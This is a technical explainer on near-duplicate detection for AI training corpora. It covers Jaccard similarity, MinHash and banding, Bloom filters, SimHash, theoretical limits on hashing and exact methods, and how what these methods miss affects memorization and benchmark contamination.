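# Near-duplicate detection: what it misses, and the effect on memorization and benchmark contamination

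## What counts as a near-duplicate

Near-duplicate detection means finding items in a collection that are nearly identical, such as the same agency story on two newspapers' sites or the same photograph saved at two sizes. Search engines began using it in the 1990s to keep repeated pages out of their results. AI developers now use it on training corpora, the collections of text or images from which models learn, and call removing the copies deduplication.

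Web corpora contain many copies of the same text. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that one 61-word sentence of wedding-decoration advice appears 61,036 times in C4, a corpus of about 360 million web pages. The makers of C4 had already removed repeated paragraphs.

Repeated text wastes computation. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much. The team trained models of up to 344 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), drawing 10% of the text from a small pool of repeated documents and 90% from documents outside that pool. The damage peaked at an intermediate number of repeats, on the order of a hundred for the largest model. At that peak, the model did no better than one trained without repeats using 67% of the computation, so making a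 tenth of the training text repeats wasted about a third of the computation. This was the worst setting the team found, it applies to exact copies in small models, and the 67% estimate comes from a curve through only six runs.

Copies also make verbatim memorization more likely, meaning that a model can reproduce a training passage exactly or almost exactly. The usual test, described in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), is to give the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a training passage and check whether it continues with the next 50. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) also require the model to assign the passage a higher probability than comparable text it was not trained on, because a capable model can guess a short or formulaic continuation.

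The other worry is contamination, which occurs when the training data contains benchmark test items or equivalent items. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for scoring models, and a model trained on them can score well without the general ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

Comparing every item with every other is impractical for large collections because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. N items make N(N−1)/2 pairs, so a billion documents make about 5×10<sup>17</sup>. *FOLD* (Bore, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) ran the full comparison on 3 million web documents, using compressed signatures in place of the texts, and it took five days on a 32-core machine. At the same speed, a billion documents would take about 1,500 years. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) reports deduplicating more than 30 billion documents, and a full comparison of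 that many would take over 900 times as long as for a billion. Every pipeline of this size takes a shortcut, and what the shortcut misses depends first on what its designers designed it to find.

### Four kinds of duplicate

An exact duplicate matches the original byte for byte or token for token, such as one press release posted at two web addresses. Finding exact duplicates takes little compute, because a program can hash each document into a short fingerprint and look for repeated fingerprints instead of comparing documents in pairs. But a difference of one comma changes the hash, so this method misses the match. In a corpus of news sentences, Lee's team found a sentence about leaving for California in 1979 twice, once with a comma after the year and once without.

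Two items are near-duplicates if they share most of their surface content. Many of the near-duplicates that Lee and colleagues found in C4 were machine-generated text, such as a flight advertisement that appears once for travellers from Canada and once for travellers from the USA, with the same sentences but different months and airports. Typical near-duplicates of an image are a recompressed or rescaled file, a crop, or a mirror image. *MONET* (2026) removed copies like these from its image dataset and kept pictures that merely show similar things.

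*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) defines a fuzzy duplicate as a passage that matches another except that some tokens are missing, replaced or shuffled. An example is a standard contract clause that appears in two otherwise unrelated agreements with different names and dates. Engineers also use the term "fuzzy deduplication", as Yang and colleagues do, to mean removing near-duplicate documents. A pipeline can remove all of those documents and still leave the clause in both agreements.

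Semantic duplicates, such as translations and paraphrases, share content or a task but not wording. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) gives an example from MBPP, a benchmark of short programming problems. One problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of lists still to process, while a function the researchers found in a training corpus does the same task by calling itself on each inner list. The two programs have almost no lines in common. Under the paper's functional criterion, a training item duplicates a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item.

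The amount of duplication found depends considerably on whether the search compares documents or passages. Lee and colleagues searched the same corpora for whole documents that nearly match and for runs of 50 tokens that recur verbatim in another document. In C4, the document search flagged 3.04% of training documents, while the passage search flagged 7.18% of all tokens. In the corpus of news sentences, the document search flagged 4.86% of documents and the passage search only 0.76% of tokens, because nine in ten entries are shorter than 50 tokens and so can't contain a match. Neither search finds everything the other does. Of the documents that the document search removed from C4, 23% shared no 50-token run with any other document.

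### Measuring overlap

To compare two documents a program needs a number, and the standard one starts from shingles. A shingle is a run of n consecutive words or characters, also called an n-gram, and a document becomes the set of its shingles. The eight words "a rose is a rose is a rose" contain five runs of four words, but two of them are repeats, so the set has three members. The Jaccard similarity of two documents with shingle sets A and B is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles in either:

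J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity score runs from 0, for sets with no overlap, to 1, for identical sets. A pipeline's designers pick a threshold, very often 0.8, and treat pairs at or above it as duplicates.

Large pipelines usually apply the threshold in two stages. A fast stage proposes candidate pairs, typically by MinHash and banding, a hashing method that compares only documents whose compressed signatures partly agree. A slower stage then checks each candidate. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a pipeline for the main training text of a language model with about 501 billion parameters. After removing exact duplicates by content hash, the pipeline uses MinHash to propose pairs and then, for most pairs, counts the token insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the two documents. For the tasks used later in training, the company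 computed the exact Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair instead. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) also uses exact Jaccard similarity to build its Somali web corpus, while the multilingual pipeline in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses the similarity estimated from the signatures.

Recall is the share of true duplicate pairs that such a system finds, and precision is the share of the pairs it flags that are duplicates. The checking stage can improve precision by rejecting bad candidates, but it can't improve recall, because it only examines pairs that the fast stage proposed.

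Recall is also hard to measure because it requires knowing the true pairs. In the 3-million-document trial by Bore and colleagues, the best scalable method, IBM's Data Prep Kit, found 92% of the near-duplicates that the five-day comparison had found. The team had no such reference for larger collections, so it scored its own system against the IBM tool and reported 94% to 97% recall at 30 million documents. If the IBM tool still found 92% of the true duplicates at that size, 95% recall against it guarantees only about 87% of them.

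### One changed word

Even a perfect set of labels would depend on one particular definition of a near-duplicate. If a 100-word text has no repeated shingles, changing one word in the middle changes five of its 96 five-word shingles. The two versions then share 91 shingles and each has five of its own, for 101 distinct shingles in all, so their Jaccard similarity is 91/101, or about 0.90.

With 13-word shingles, the text has 88 shingles, and the changed word appears in 13 of them. The two versions share 75 shingles, and each has 13 of its own. The total is again 101, so the similarity is 75/101, or about 0.74. At a threshold of 0.8, the edited version counts as a duplicate with the shorter shingles but not with 13-word shingles.

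Changing one interior word in a text of L words gives a similarity of 1 − 2n/(L+1), where n is the number of words per shingle. At a threshold of 0.8, a 100-word text with one such change still counts as a duplicate with 10-word shingles but not with 11-word shingles. With 13-word shingles, the text must have at least 129 words to still count. Greater length doesn't help if the number of edits grows in proportion. Changing ten well-separated words in a 1,000-word article gives a similarity of about 0.90 with 5-word shingles and 0.77 with 13-word shingles.

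Pipelines differ in these settings. MassiveText, a 2021 corpus, used 13-grams with a threshold of 0.8, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024). *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) still used 13 tokens. The mathematics corpus in *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) uses runs of 24 characters. The table applies several of these rules to the one-word edit. Its values for the character-based rules are approximate because they assume a text of about 600 characters and a five-letter word that changes completely.

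| Pipeline | Shingle | Threshold | Similarity after the edit | Duplicate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mix, MinHash, and Match* | 5 characters | 0.8 | 0.97 | yes |
| Reflection AI, later training tasks | 7 characters | 0.95 | 0.96 | yes |
| *SomaliWeb v1* | 3 words | 0.80 | 0.94 | yes |
| *Nemotron-CC-Math* | 24 characters | 0.8 | 0.91 | yes |
| MassiveText | 13-gram, taken as 13 words | 0.8 | 0.74 | no |

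Whether two texts count as near-duplicates depends on the threshold as much as the shingle. Changing a second word lowers the 7-character similarity to about 0.93, so Reflection AI would keep both texts. If one of them belonged to an evaluation set, the company would still flag the pair, because it lowers its threshold to 0.80 for evaluation sets to catch more possible contamination.

### Search misses and definition misses

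A duplicate can therefore survive for two reasons. In a search miss, the pair meets the definition but the method fails to find it, usually because the fast stage did not select it for comparison. In a definition miss, the pair does harm but falls outside the definition, so even comparing all 5×10<sup>17</sup> pairs would not remove it. The 100-word text with one changed word can be either. With 5-word shingles and a threshold of 0.8, the two versions count as near-duplicates, so keeping both is a search miss. With 13-word shingles and the same threshold, they do not, so keeping both is a definition miss if the second copy does harm.

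Reflection AI acknowledges that the fast stage of its pipeline may fail to retrieve some pairs above the similarity threshold, and that paraphrases, translations and short questions inside long documents can fall below it. For example, if a 5,000-word web page quotes a 50-word test question in full, the question has 46 five-word shingles and the page has 4,996, so their Jaccard similarity is under 0.01.

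The company therefore used a different measure to compare its main training text with evaluation data, the share of the test item's 13-token shingles that appear anywhere in the training document. It removed documents that scored 30% or more. The page scores 100% on this measure, while a more thorough search using the previous measure would still have missed it.

Detectors miss fuzzy duplicates in a similar way. Replacing ten randomly chosen words in a 100-word passage gives an expected Jaccard similarity of roughly 0.41 with 5-word shingles and 0.13 with 13-word ones, far below any threshold in the table. The gap is even wider for semantic duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues tested published decontamination methods, which search training data for benchmark items and remove the matches, on semantic duplicates they had already confirmed. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them.

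More computation reduces search misses, but reducing definition misses requires a looser rule, which lowers precision. The whole-document matcher that Lee and colleagues built already paired the Wikipedia pages for two different categories of one television award, because both pages open with the same boilerplate. Removing one of them might suit someone worried about wasted computation, but not someone who wants the model to know who won.

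The right definition may also depend on the model. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) took 1,000 English web documents and their translations into Chinese, French and German, and computed the direction in which training on each text would change the parameters of models of different sizes. In the weaker models, the directions for a document and its translation were often no more alike than those for two unrelated English documents. They became more alike as models became more capable, so the translation acted more like an exact copy. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers could not train models large enough to treat translations as repeats and instead used exact copies to measure the effect on training. If the pattern holds at larger scale, a corpus that has no duplicates for a small model contains some for a large one.

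## How hashing trades recall against compute

Search misses come mostly from the fast stage of a pipeline, which in text deduplication usually consists of MinHash and banding. Both are random procedures with simple formulas, so a designer can calculate the chance of missing a pair of a given similarity and the compute needed to lower that chance.

### MinHash signatures

Andrei Broder and colleagues devised MinHash to cluster web pages for the AltaVista search engine, according to *Set Similarity Search Beyond MinHash* (Christiani and Pagh, 2016).

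MinHash works on a document's set of shingles. A hash function turns each shingle into a number that is effectively random but always the same for that shingle, and MinHash keeps only the smallest number. It does this with k different hash functions, and the k resulting minimums are the document's MinHash signature. A signature of 112 eight-byte numbers takes 896 bytes, regardless of the document's length.

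Two documents A and B agree at any one position of their signatures with probability equal to their Jaccard similarity J. Because the hashes are effectively random, each of the |A ∪ B| shingles in the two documents combined is equally likely to have the smallest hash. If the shingle with the smallest hash occurs in both documents, it is the minimum for both, and the signatures agree at that position. If it occurs in only one, that document's minimum is smaller than every hash in the other, and the signatures differ. The probability of agreement is therefore |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which is J. For the 100-word text with one changed word, compared by five-word shingles, each position agrees with probability 0.90.

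The share of the k positions that agree is an estimate of J. Each position agrees with probability J, so its variance is J(1−J). Averaging k independent positions divides the variance by k, which gives the estimate a standard error of √(J(1−J)/k). At a similarity of 0.8, the standard error is 0.05 with the 64 hashes in *SomaliWeb v1* and 0.038 with the 112 in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*. Halving the error takes four times as many hashes, and reducing it to 0.01 at that similarity would take 1,600.

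### Banding

Signatures reduce the compute needed for each comparison but not the number of comparisons. Banding reduces that number. The program splits each signature into b bands of r hashes and groups the documents by the contents of each band. Two documents become a candidate pair if they match on at least one whole band, and the program never compares the other pairs.

For a pair of similarity s, all r hashes in a given band agree with probability s<sup>r</sup>, so the band fails to match with probability 1 − s<sup>r</sup>. All b bands fail with probability (1 − s<sup>r</sup>)<sup>b</sup>. The pair therefore becomes a candidate with probability

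P(s) = 1 − (1 − s<sup>r</sup>)<sup>b</sup>

The table gives this probability for four settings, all with a similarity threshold of 0.8. The last setting comes from *LSHBloom* (Khan, Underwood and colleagues, 2024), which reports that the standard method splits 128 hashes into nine bands at that threshold. The row assumes 13 hashes per band, which uses 117 of the 128.

| Setting | Bands × hashes | s = 0.5 | s = 0.6 | s = 0.7 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.9 |
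|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SomaliWeb v1* | 16 × 4 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.9998 | above 0.9999 |
| *Mix, MinHash, and Match* | 14 × 8 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.9996 |
| *Nemotron-CC-Math* | 20 × 13 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.997 |
| Khan and colleagues | 9 × 13 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

For the first row, the Somali paper lists 0.984 at a similarity of 0.8 and 0.632 at 0.5. Both figures are errors, since the formula gives 0.9998 and 0.644.

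Each row is an S-shaped curve that is steepest near s = (1/b)<sup>1/r</sup>, which is 0.50 for the Somali setting, 0.72 for 14 bands of 8, 0.79 for 20 bands of 13 and 0.84 for nine bands of 13. A setting that targets 0.8 therefore has no sharp cutoff there. With 20 bands of 13, about a third of the pairs at exactly 0.8 never become candidates, while 18% of the pairs at 0.7 do. The Somali setting catches nearly all pairs above its threshold, but it also proposes most pairs at 0.5, which the checking stage must then remove.

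### Losses in the check

The check can also lose pairs if it relies on the signatures. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* counts a candidate pair as a duplicate only if its estimated similarity is at least 0.8, which with 112 hashes means agreement at 90 or more positions. A pair whose true similarity is exactly 0.8 agrees at 89.6 positions on average, so it passes only about half the time, although banding proposes 92% of such pairs. At a true similarity of 0.85, the check still rejects about 7% of pairs. It also passes about 11% of pairs with a true similarity of 0.75, so the pipeline deletes documents that are not duplicates by its own definition.

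More hashes narrow the range of similarities in which these errors are common, but a pair exactly at the threshold always has a roughly even chance of being misclassified. The exact Jaccard check in the Somali pipeline avoids this problem, but it requires fetching or rebuilding the full shingle sets, which for a very large corpus means moving a lot of text between machines.

### From one pair to a whole corpus

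The banding formula gives the chance of catching a pair whose similarity is already known. The recall of the fast stage over a whole corpus is the average of that chance over the duplicate pairs the corpus really contains. If f(s) is the distribution of similarities among the pairs at or above the threshold T, recall is

R = ∫<sub>T</sub><sup>1</sup> P(s) f(s) ds

Designers rarely know f, so they usually leave it out. Khan's team follows the common practice of integrating the miss probability 1 − P(s) from T to 1 and the false-candidate probability P(s) from 0 to T, then choosing b and r to make both integrals small. For nine bands of 13 hashes and a threshold of 0.8, the miss integral is 0.033. Dividing by the interval's width, 0.2, gives an average miss rate of 17%. A corpus has that miss rate only if its duplicate pairs are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.

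If all the pairs instead have similarities between 0.80 and 0.85, as they might where editors rework every article they reprint, the same nine bands find only 54% of them. If all the pairs are above 0.95, as with mirrored pages that differ in a date or a footer, the bands find more than 99.8%. Recall can therefore be 54%, 83% or nearly 100% with the same software and settings, and the integral is identical in all three cases.

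The integral for false candidates is even less realistic, because it gives pairs at 0.05 the same weight as pairs at 0.7. Nearly all of the 5×10<sup>17</sup> pairs in a billion documents have a similarity close to zero. Measuring f on the corpus is also difficult, because the pairs a pipeline finds include too few from just above the threshold. Record linkage researchers, who call the fast stage blocking, have worked on estimating what it misses.

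### What a gain in recall costs

With r fixed, catching more pairs requires more bands, and the number needed rises quickly with r. The table shows what it takes to propose 99% of the pairs at a similarity of exactly 0.8 in a collection of a billion documents. It assumes that the index stores one eight-byte key per band and that stock phrases give every unrelated pair a similarity of 0.05.

| Hashes per band | Bands | Total hashes | Band keys | Pairs at 0.5 proposed | Unrelated pairs proposed |
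|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 36 | 72 GB | 44% | 3×10<sup>13</sup> |
| 8 | 26 | 208 | 208 GB | 10% | 5×10<sup>8</sup> |
| 13 | 82 | 1,066 | 656 GB | 1% | 500 |

Short bands need few hashes and little storage, but they send many unrelated pairs to the checking stage. Bore and colleagues' five-day comparison of 3 million documents checked about 10 million pairs a second. At that speed, checking the unrelated pairs in the first row would take a month, and checking those in the second row would take less than a minute. Long bands leave almost nothing to check, but a 1,000-word document then needs about a million hash evaluations instead of 36,000, and the index is nine times as large.

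Real corpora fall between these cases, and the number of pairs in the middle of the similarity range matters more than the total. A corpus full of product pages built from one template may have billions of pairs with similarity near 0.5, and a designer who uses short bands to raise recall there will have to check 44% of them.

Adding hashes also brings diminishing returns. Khan and colleagues tested MinHash with banding on about 25,000 scientific documents with planted duplicates, measuring F1, a score that combines precision and recall. F1 rose with the number of hashes up to 128, but hardly changed between 128 and 256. The similarity threshold affected F1 more than the number of hashes did.

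### Bloom filters

An index of band keys grows with the corpus. Khan's team estimated, by extrapolating from smaller runs, that the standard index would take about 23 TB for 5 billion documents. That index stores the keys in a searchable tree along with references to the documents. Their alternative replaces the tree with one Bloom filter per band.

A Bloom filter is a long array of bits, all zero at first. To insert a key, the program hashes it to several positions in the array and sets those bits to one. To look a key up, it checks whether all of the key's bits are one. A stored key's bits are always one, so the filter never misses it. A new key's bits may also all be one because other keys happened to set them, and the program then wrongly treats the key as stored.

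The filter therefore adds false positives to banding but no misses. If each of the b filters gives a false positive with probability p, together they wrongly flag a document with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>b</sup>, and each filter needs −n ln p / (ln 2)<sup>2</sup> bits for n documents. With nine bands and an overall error probability of 10<sup>−15</sup>, the filters for 5 billion documents take 425 GB, or about 85 bytes per document, compared with 4,600 for the tree. At 10<sup>−5</sup> they take 160 GB, and false positives would remove about 50,000 of the 5 billion documents.

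The filters are faster as well. On a collection of 39 million papers and abstracts, the whole job took 5 hours instead of 14 on one 32-core machine. Computing the signatures took the same time, and the saving came from inserting and looking up keys. The team extrapolates that 5 billion documents would take 30 days instead of 77.

Khan's team gives up the checking stage in return. A Bloom filter doesn't record which document set a bit, so the program can't fetch the earlier document and compare the two. It deletes a document whenever any band matches. With nine bands of 13 hashes, a document whose only close match has a similarity of 0.7 has an 8% chance of being deleted. Adding bands would improve the low recall of this setting, but it would also raise that chance, with no exact comparison to catch the mistakes.

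### SimHash and graph search

SimHash, which Moses Charikar introduced in 2002, compresses a document much further than MinHash does. It assigns each shingle a random direction, adds up the directions of all the shingles in the document, and records which side of each of, say, 64 random planes the sum falls on, producing a hash of 64 bits, or eight bytes. Two documents match on any given bit with probability 1 − arccos(C)/π, where C is their cosine similarity. For two sets of shingles, C is the number they share divided by the square root of the product of the set sizes. Similar documents therefore have hashes that differ in few bits.

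*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon et al., 2023) used SimHash to find near-duplicates in the web-crawl part of the training corpus for BLOOM, a 2022 language model. Two documents counted as near-duplicates if their 6-gram hashes differed in at most four bits. On average, this flagged 0.7% of the documents in a language, ranging from 0.07% to 2.7%.

Part of the reason may be that the rule is strict. With 64-bit hashes, an expected difference of four bits corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.98, or a Jaccard similarity of about 0.96 for documents of equal length. A 100-word text and a copy with one word changed have a cosine similarity of 0.94 when compared by their six-word shingles. Their hashes differ in about seven bits on average, and in four or fewer only about 13% of the time.

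The rule also flagged long documents that were not duplicates. Laurençon's team attributes this to SimHash treating a document as an unordered bag of fragments, which makes long documents more likely to resemble one another. The team decided to keep any flagged document of more than 6,000 characters and to search the long documents for shared passages instead. No single bit threshold would have let SimHash catch lightly edited short texts without also flagging long documents that were not duplicates.

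Graph-based search is another kind of fast stage, common where a neural network has turned each item into a vector, as with images. The program links each vector to some of its near neighbours. To find a new item's neighbours, it starts somewhere in the graph, repeatedly moves to the linked vector closest to the new item, and stops when no link brings it closer. Keeping a longer list of places to explore raises both recall and running time. These searches are often very fast, but no formula like the one for banding gives the chance of missing a pair. That chance depends on the shape of the graph around the pair, so a designer has to measure recall on a sample whose true neighbours are known.

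### Limits on hashing

The cost table follows a general law. Suppose that one hash agrees with probability p for similar pairs and with probability q for dissimilar ones, and that the corpus has n documents. If r is large enough to make q<sup>r</sup> equal to 1/n, each document meets about one false candidate per band. A similar pair then agrees on a band with probability p<sup>r</sup> = n<sup>−ρ</sup>, where

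ρ = ln(1/p) / ln(1/q)

The program therefore needs about n<sup>ρ</sup> bands to have a good chance of catching the pair, and a few times that many to make catching it nearly certain. The total work grows roughly as n<sup>1+ρ</sup> instead of n<sup>2</sup>.

For MinHash, p and q are the two similarities. If near-duplicates have a similarity of 0.8 and all other pairs have 0.05 or less, ρ is 0.07 and a billion documents need about five bands. If other pairs can be as similar as 0.5, ρ is 0.32 and the same documents need about 790 bands. Theorists have asked how far a better hash function could lower ρ.

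In *Optimal lower bounds for locality sensitive hashing (except when q is tiny)*, O'Donnell, Wu and Zhou (2009) proved that ρ is at least 1/c, minus a term that vanishes as the number of dimensions grows. Here, similar pairs are at most some distance r apart, and dissimilar pairs are at least c times r apart. The result holds for Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two bit strings differ, and for Jaccard distance, which is 1 − J.

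In the core of the proof, each bit of a random string is flipped with a small probability. K(t) is the chance that the old and new strings get the same hash, where t measures the amount of flipping. For any family of hash functions, K(t) is a sum of decaying exponentials with non-negative weights, so ln K(t) is convex in t. With no flipping, K is 1 and ln K is 0, so convexity means that flipping c times as much lowers ln K by at most c times as much. This gives ln(1/q) ≤ c ln(1/p), or equivalently ρ ≥ 1/c.

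The theorem has three conditions. First, the designer chooses the hash functions without looking at the data. Second, q is not vanishingly small, which is the condition in the paper's subtitle. Without it, one could define a separate hash function for every possible similar pair, under which only those two items collide. Dissimilar pairs would never collide and ρ would be 0, but a similar pair would collide only when the program happened to draw that pair's function. Third, the distances are small relative to the number of dimensions, which is not the case in deduplication with similarities of 0.8 and 0.5. These are Jaccard distances of 0.2 and 0.5, so c is 2.5 and 1/c is 0.4. MinHash has a lower ρ, 0.32, without contradicting the theorem.

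MinHash can be improved on at the similarities that matter here, and Christiani and Pagh found a way to do so for sets of equal size. MinHash samples one shingle from each document, which they observed is a poor way to find evidence of similarity between two sets with little overlap. If each of t shingles goes into the sample with probability 1/t, the sample still has one member on average, but two such samples overlap almost twice as often as two MinHash samples. Their method, Chosen Path, builds longer combinations of shingles step by step, keeping each extension with a probability set so that similar sets are likely to share a surviving combination.

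Chosen Path lowers ρ from ln(1/j<sub>1</sub>)/ln(1/j<sub>2</sub>) by replacing each similarity j with 2j/(1+j). Its authors give the example of j<sub>1</sub> = 0.2 and j<sub>2</sub> = 0.1, where ρ falls from 0.698 to 0.644. At 0.8 and 0.5, ρ falls from 0.32 to 0.29, which for a billion documents cuts the 790 bands to the equivalent of about 410, ignoring constant factors. They also prove that no method that chooses its hash functions without looking at the data can achieve a lower ρ under their measure of overlap, the number of shared shingles divided by the size of the larger set.

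Methods that adapt to the data can achieve a lower ρ than MinHash. Christiani and Pagh's formula for the best of them gives a ρ of 0.20 at similarities of 0.8 and 0.5, which reduces the 790 to about 63. The formula leaves out terms that shrink only slowly as the corpus grows, and they note that such terms affect most theoretical advances of the previous decade. MinHash has no such term and is easy to program, which partly explains why pipelines still use it.

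Christiani and Pagh's comparison between methods becomes complicated when documents differ in length, as real ones do. In *Subsets and Supermajorities* (2019), Ahle and Knudsen solved the problem for sets of any sizes known in advance and showed that their method is optimal among hashing-based ones when the sets are random. Almost all of this theory gives guarantees for the worst possible data. *Set Similarity Search for Skewed Data* (2018) contrasts this worst case with data drawn from a known distribution. Text is of the second kind, with a few very common shingles and many rare ones.

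### Hashing without misses

Bands of independently chosen hashes always leave some chance of missing a pair, however many bands are used. Pagh (2015), in *Covering LSH*, removed this chance for Hamming distance by choosing the hashes together. Each hash consists of a string's bits at certain positions, and two strings match on a hash if they agree at all of its positions. Pagh chose the positions so that any two strings differing in at most R places match on at least one hash.

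In the smallest interesting example, strings have seven bits and R = 2. Pagh gives seven hashes, each of which reads four positions and ignores three. Each hash ignores three of the 21 possible pairs of positions, and the seven hashes together ignore every pair exactly once. So if two strings differ in two positions, one hash ignores both and gives the strings the same value.

The general construction labels every position with a string of R + 1 bits and makes one hash for every non-zero string v of the same length. That hash uses the positions whose labels share an odd number of ones with v. The labels of R differing positions span at most R of the R + 1 dimensions, so some non-zero v shares an even number of ones with each of them, and the hash for that v uses none of the differing positions.

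The guarantee adds little compute when R is small. In general, the exponent is at most ln 4 (about 1.39) times that of ordinary hashing. But the guarantee applies only to Hamming distance, so a program could find every pair of SimHashes that differ in at most four bits and would still miss near-duplicate documents whose hashes happen to differ in seven.

*Optimal Las Vegas Locality Sensitive Data Structures* (Ahle, 2017) removed the factor of 1.39 and extended the guarantee to Jaccard similarity for sets of equal size, with the same exponent as Chosen Path. Ahle points out that when ordinary hashing reports no match, confirming it requires comparing the item with everything, which is a serious defect in applications such as fingerprint databases. His exponent includes an extra term on the order of 1/√(log n). For a billion documents, that term is about 0.2 before constants, compared with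 a main term of 0.29 at similarities of 0.8 and 0.5, so the method may not be worthwhile at the size of current corpora.

### How hard exact search is

All of these methods guarantee a fast search for pairs with a similarity of 0.8 only if the program is also allowed to check or return pairs somewhat below 0.8. There is good evidence that exact search can't be fast on every input.

The evidence rests on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unproved assumption about logical formulas. Checking every setting of m true-or-false variables to see whether any satisfies a formula takes 2<sup>m</sup> steps, and under the hypothesis no algorithm does substantially better for formulas with long enough clauses. This problem can be turned into a search for near-duplicates by splitting the variables into two halves and writing a vector for each of the N = 2<sup>m/2</sup> settings of each half, so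 that two vectors are close exactly when their half-settings together satisfy the formula. A program that found the closest pair in N<sup>1.99</sup> steps would settle the formula in 2<sup>0.995m</sup> steps, which the hypothesis rules out.

Rubinstein (2018), in *Hardness of Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search*, extended this from exact to approximate search, using error-correcting codes to keep good and bad pairs far enough apart. For every δ above 0 there is some ε such that finding a pair within a factor 1 + ε of the closest takes about N<sup>2−δ</sup> steps. The theorem covers Euclidean, Manhattan, Hamming and edit distance, for pairs with one member from each of two sets. It doesn't give the size of ε for a given δ, and it doesn't cover looser approximation. Rubinstein notes that for Euclidean distance, finding a pair within a factor of two of the closest takes only about N<sup>8/7</sup>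 steps.

Deduplication looks for pairs within a single set, which is no harder than looking for pairs across two sets. Karthik and Manurangsi (2018), in *On Closest Pair in Euclidean Metric*, showed under the same hypothesis that it is also no easier, at least for exact search in enough dimensions. For close approximation in a single set, their lower bound is weaker, about n<sup>1.5</sup>.

None of these theorems is about Jaccard similarity, but the exact result carries over from Hamming distance. A string of d bits can be represented as the set of its position-and-bit pairs. Two strings that differ at h positions then become sets with a Jaccard similarity of (d − h)/(d + h). The closest strings therefore give the most similar sets, so a fast exact method for Jaccard similarity would also solve the Hamming problem.

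### Exact methods in practice

These results apply to worst-case inputs, and an exact method can still be fast on ordinary text. Prefix filtering is the best-known exact method for Jaccard similarity. It ranks all shingles in the corpus from rarest to most common and sorts each document's shingles in that order. For a document with m shingles and a similarity threshold T, it indexes only the first m − ⌈Tm⌉ + 1 shingles, called the prefix, and compares only documents whose prefixes share a shingle.

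Comparing only documents whose prefixes share a shingle misses no pair with J(A, B) of at least T. Let A be the document whose prefix ends earlier in the ranking. If J(A, B) is at least T, the documents share at least T|A| shingles. Suppose their prefixes had none in common. Any shared shingle in A's prefix would rank early enough to be in B's prefix too, so all the shared shingles would have to lie in the rest of A. But the rest of A has only ⌈T|A|⌉ − 1 shingles, which is fewer than T|A|.

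A 100-word text with 96 five-word shingles has a prefix of 20 shingles at a threshold of 0.8, and of 49 at 0.5. A 1,000-word text at 0.8 has a prefix of 200, compared with 14 or 20 band keys under MinHash. So the index is much larger, and it grows with document length. The search is fast only if the shingles in the prefixes are rare. If a million pages come from one template and contain little else, their prefixes overlap and the program has to compare nearly all of them with each other.

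Suffix arrays find shared passages instead of similar documents. The method treats the corpus as one long sequence and sorts every position in it by the text that follows. Positions followed by the same text end up next to each other, so a single pass comparing neighbours in the sorted list finds every passage of at least a chosen length, such as 50 tokens, that occurs more than once. The sort takes time roughly proportional to the length of the corpus. The main drawback is memory use, since a trillion-token corpus requires a trillion pointers, or 5 TB at five bytes each, on top of the text.

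A suffix array search finds only exact repeats. Changing every fiftieth token of a 1,000-token article leaves no run of 50 tokens intact, so a search for 50-token matches misses the pair, although the two versions have a Jaccard similarity of 0.82 with five-token shingles. The search always finds a 60-token clause copied word for word into two long contracts, even though the clause barely raises their Jaccard similarity.

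Laurençon and colleagues used a suffix array on documents longer than 6,000 characters, for which SimHash had proved unreliable. They found that on average 21.67% of the data, measured in bytes, was duplicated, ranging from 10.61% to 32.30% across languages. SimHash flagged 0.7% of documents, but that share isn't measured in bytes, so the two figures don't show how many duplicates SimHash missed. They do suggest that much of the repetition in long web documents is in passages rather than whole copies.

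## What text pipelines find, miss and wrongly remove

Researchers measure a pipeline's recall on real text either by comparing every pair of documents in a small collection or by planting copies in one. They have published few tests of either kind.

### Tests against a full comparison

The five-day comparison by Bore and colleagues covered 3 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The team counted two pages as near-duplicates if their similarity was 0.7 or more, then ran faster methods on the same pages.

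| Method | Time | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing every pair of signatures | 5 days | 1.00 by definition |
| IBM Data Prep Kit (MinHash and banding) | 2 hours | 0.92 |
| Prefix filtering | 9 hours | 0.82 |
| Milvus, 160 candidates per page | 3 hours | 0.76 |
| Milvus, 4 candidates per page | 1.6 hours | 0.67 |
| FAISS graph search, counting differing bits | 40 minutes | 0.61 |
| FAISS graph search, counting matching hashes | 2.3 hours | 0.51 |

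Milvus, a similarity search database, uses banding but examines only a limited number of candidates for each new page. FAISS is a software library that includes graph search.

The reference in this test also contains errors, because the five-day run compared MinHash signatures of 112 hashes instead of the texts. A pair with a true similarity of 0.75 scores below 0.7 on its signatures about 12% of the time, and a pair at 0.65 reaches 0.7 about 13% of the time. The IBM tool also checks its candidates with signatures, so the test hardly penalizes it for these errors, and the 8% it missed are mostly duplicates that banding lost. Recall is measured over pages, and a page with ten near-copies counts as found if the tool matches it with just one of them, so recall over pairs is probably lower than 0.92.

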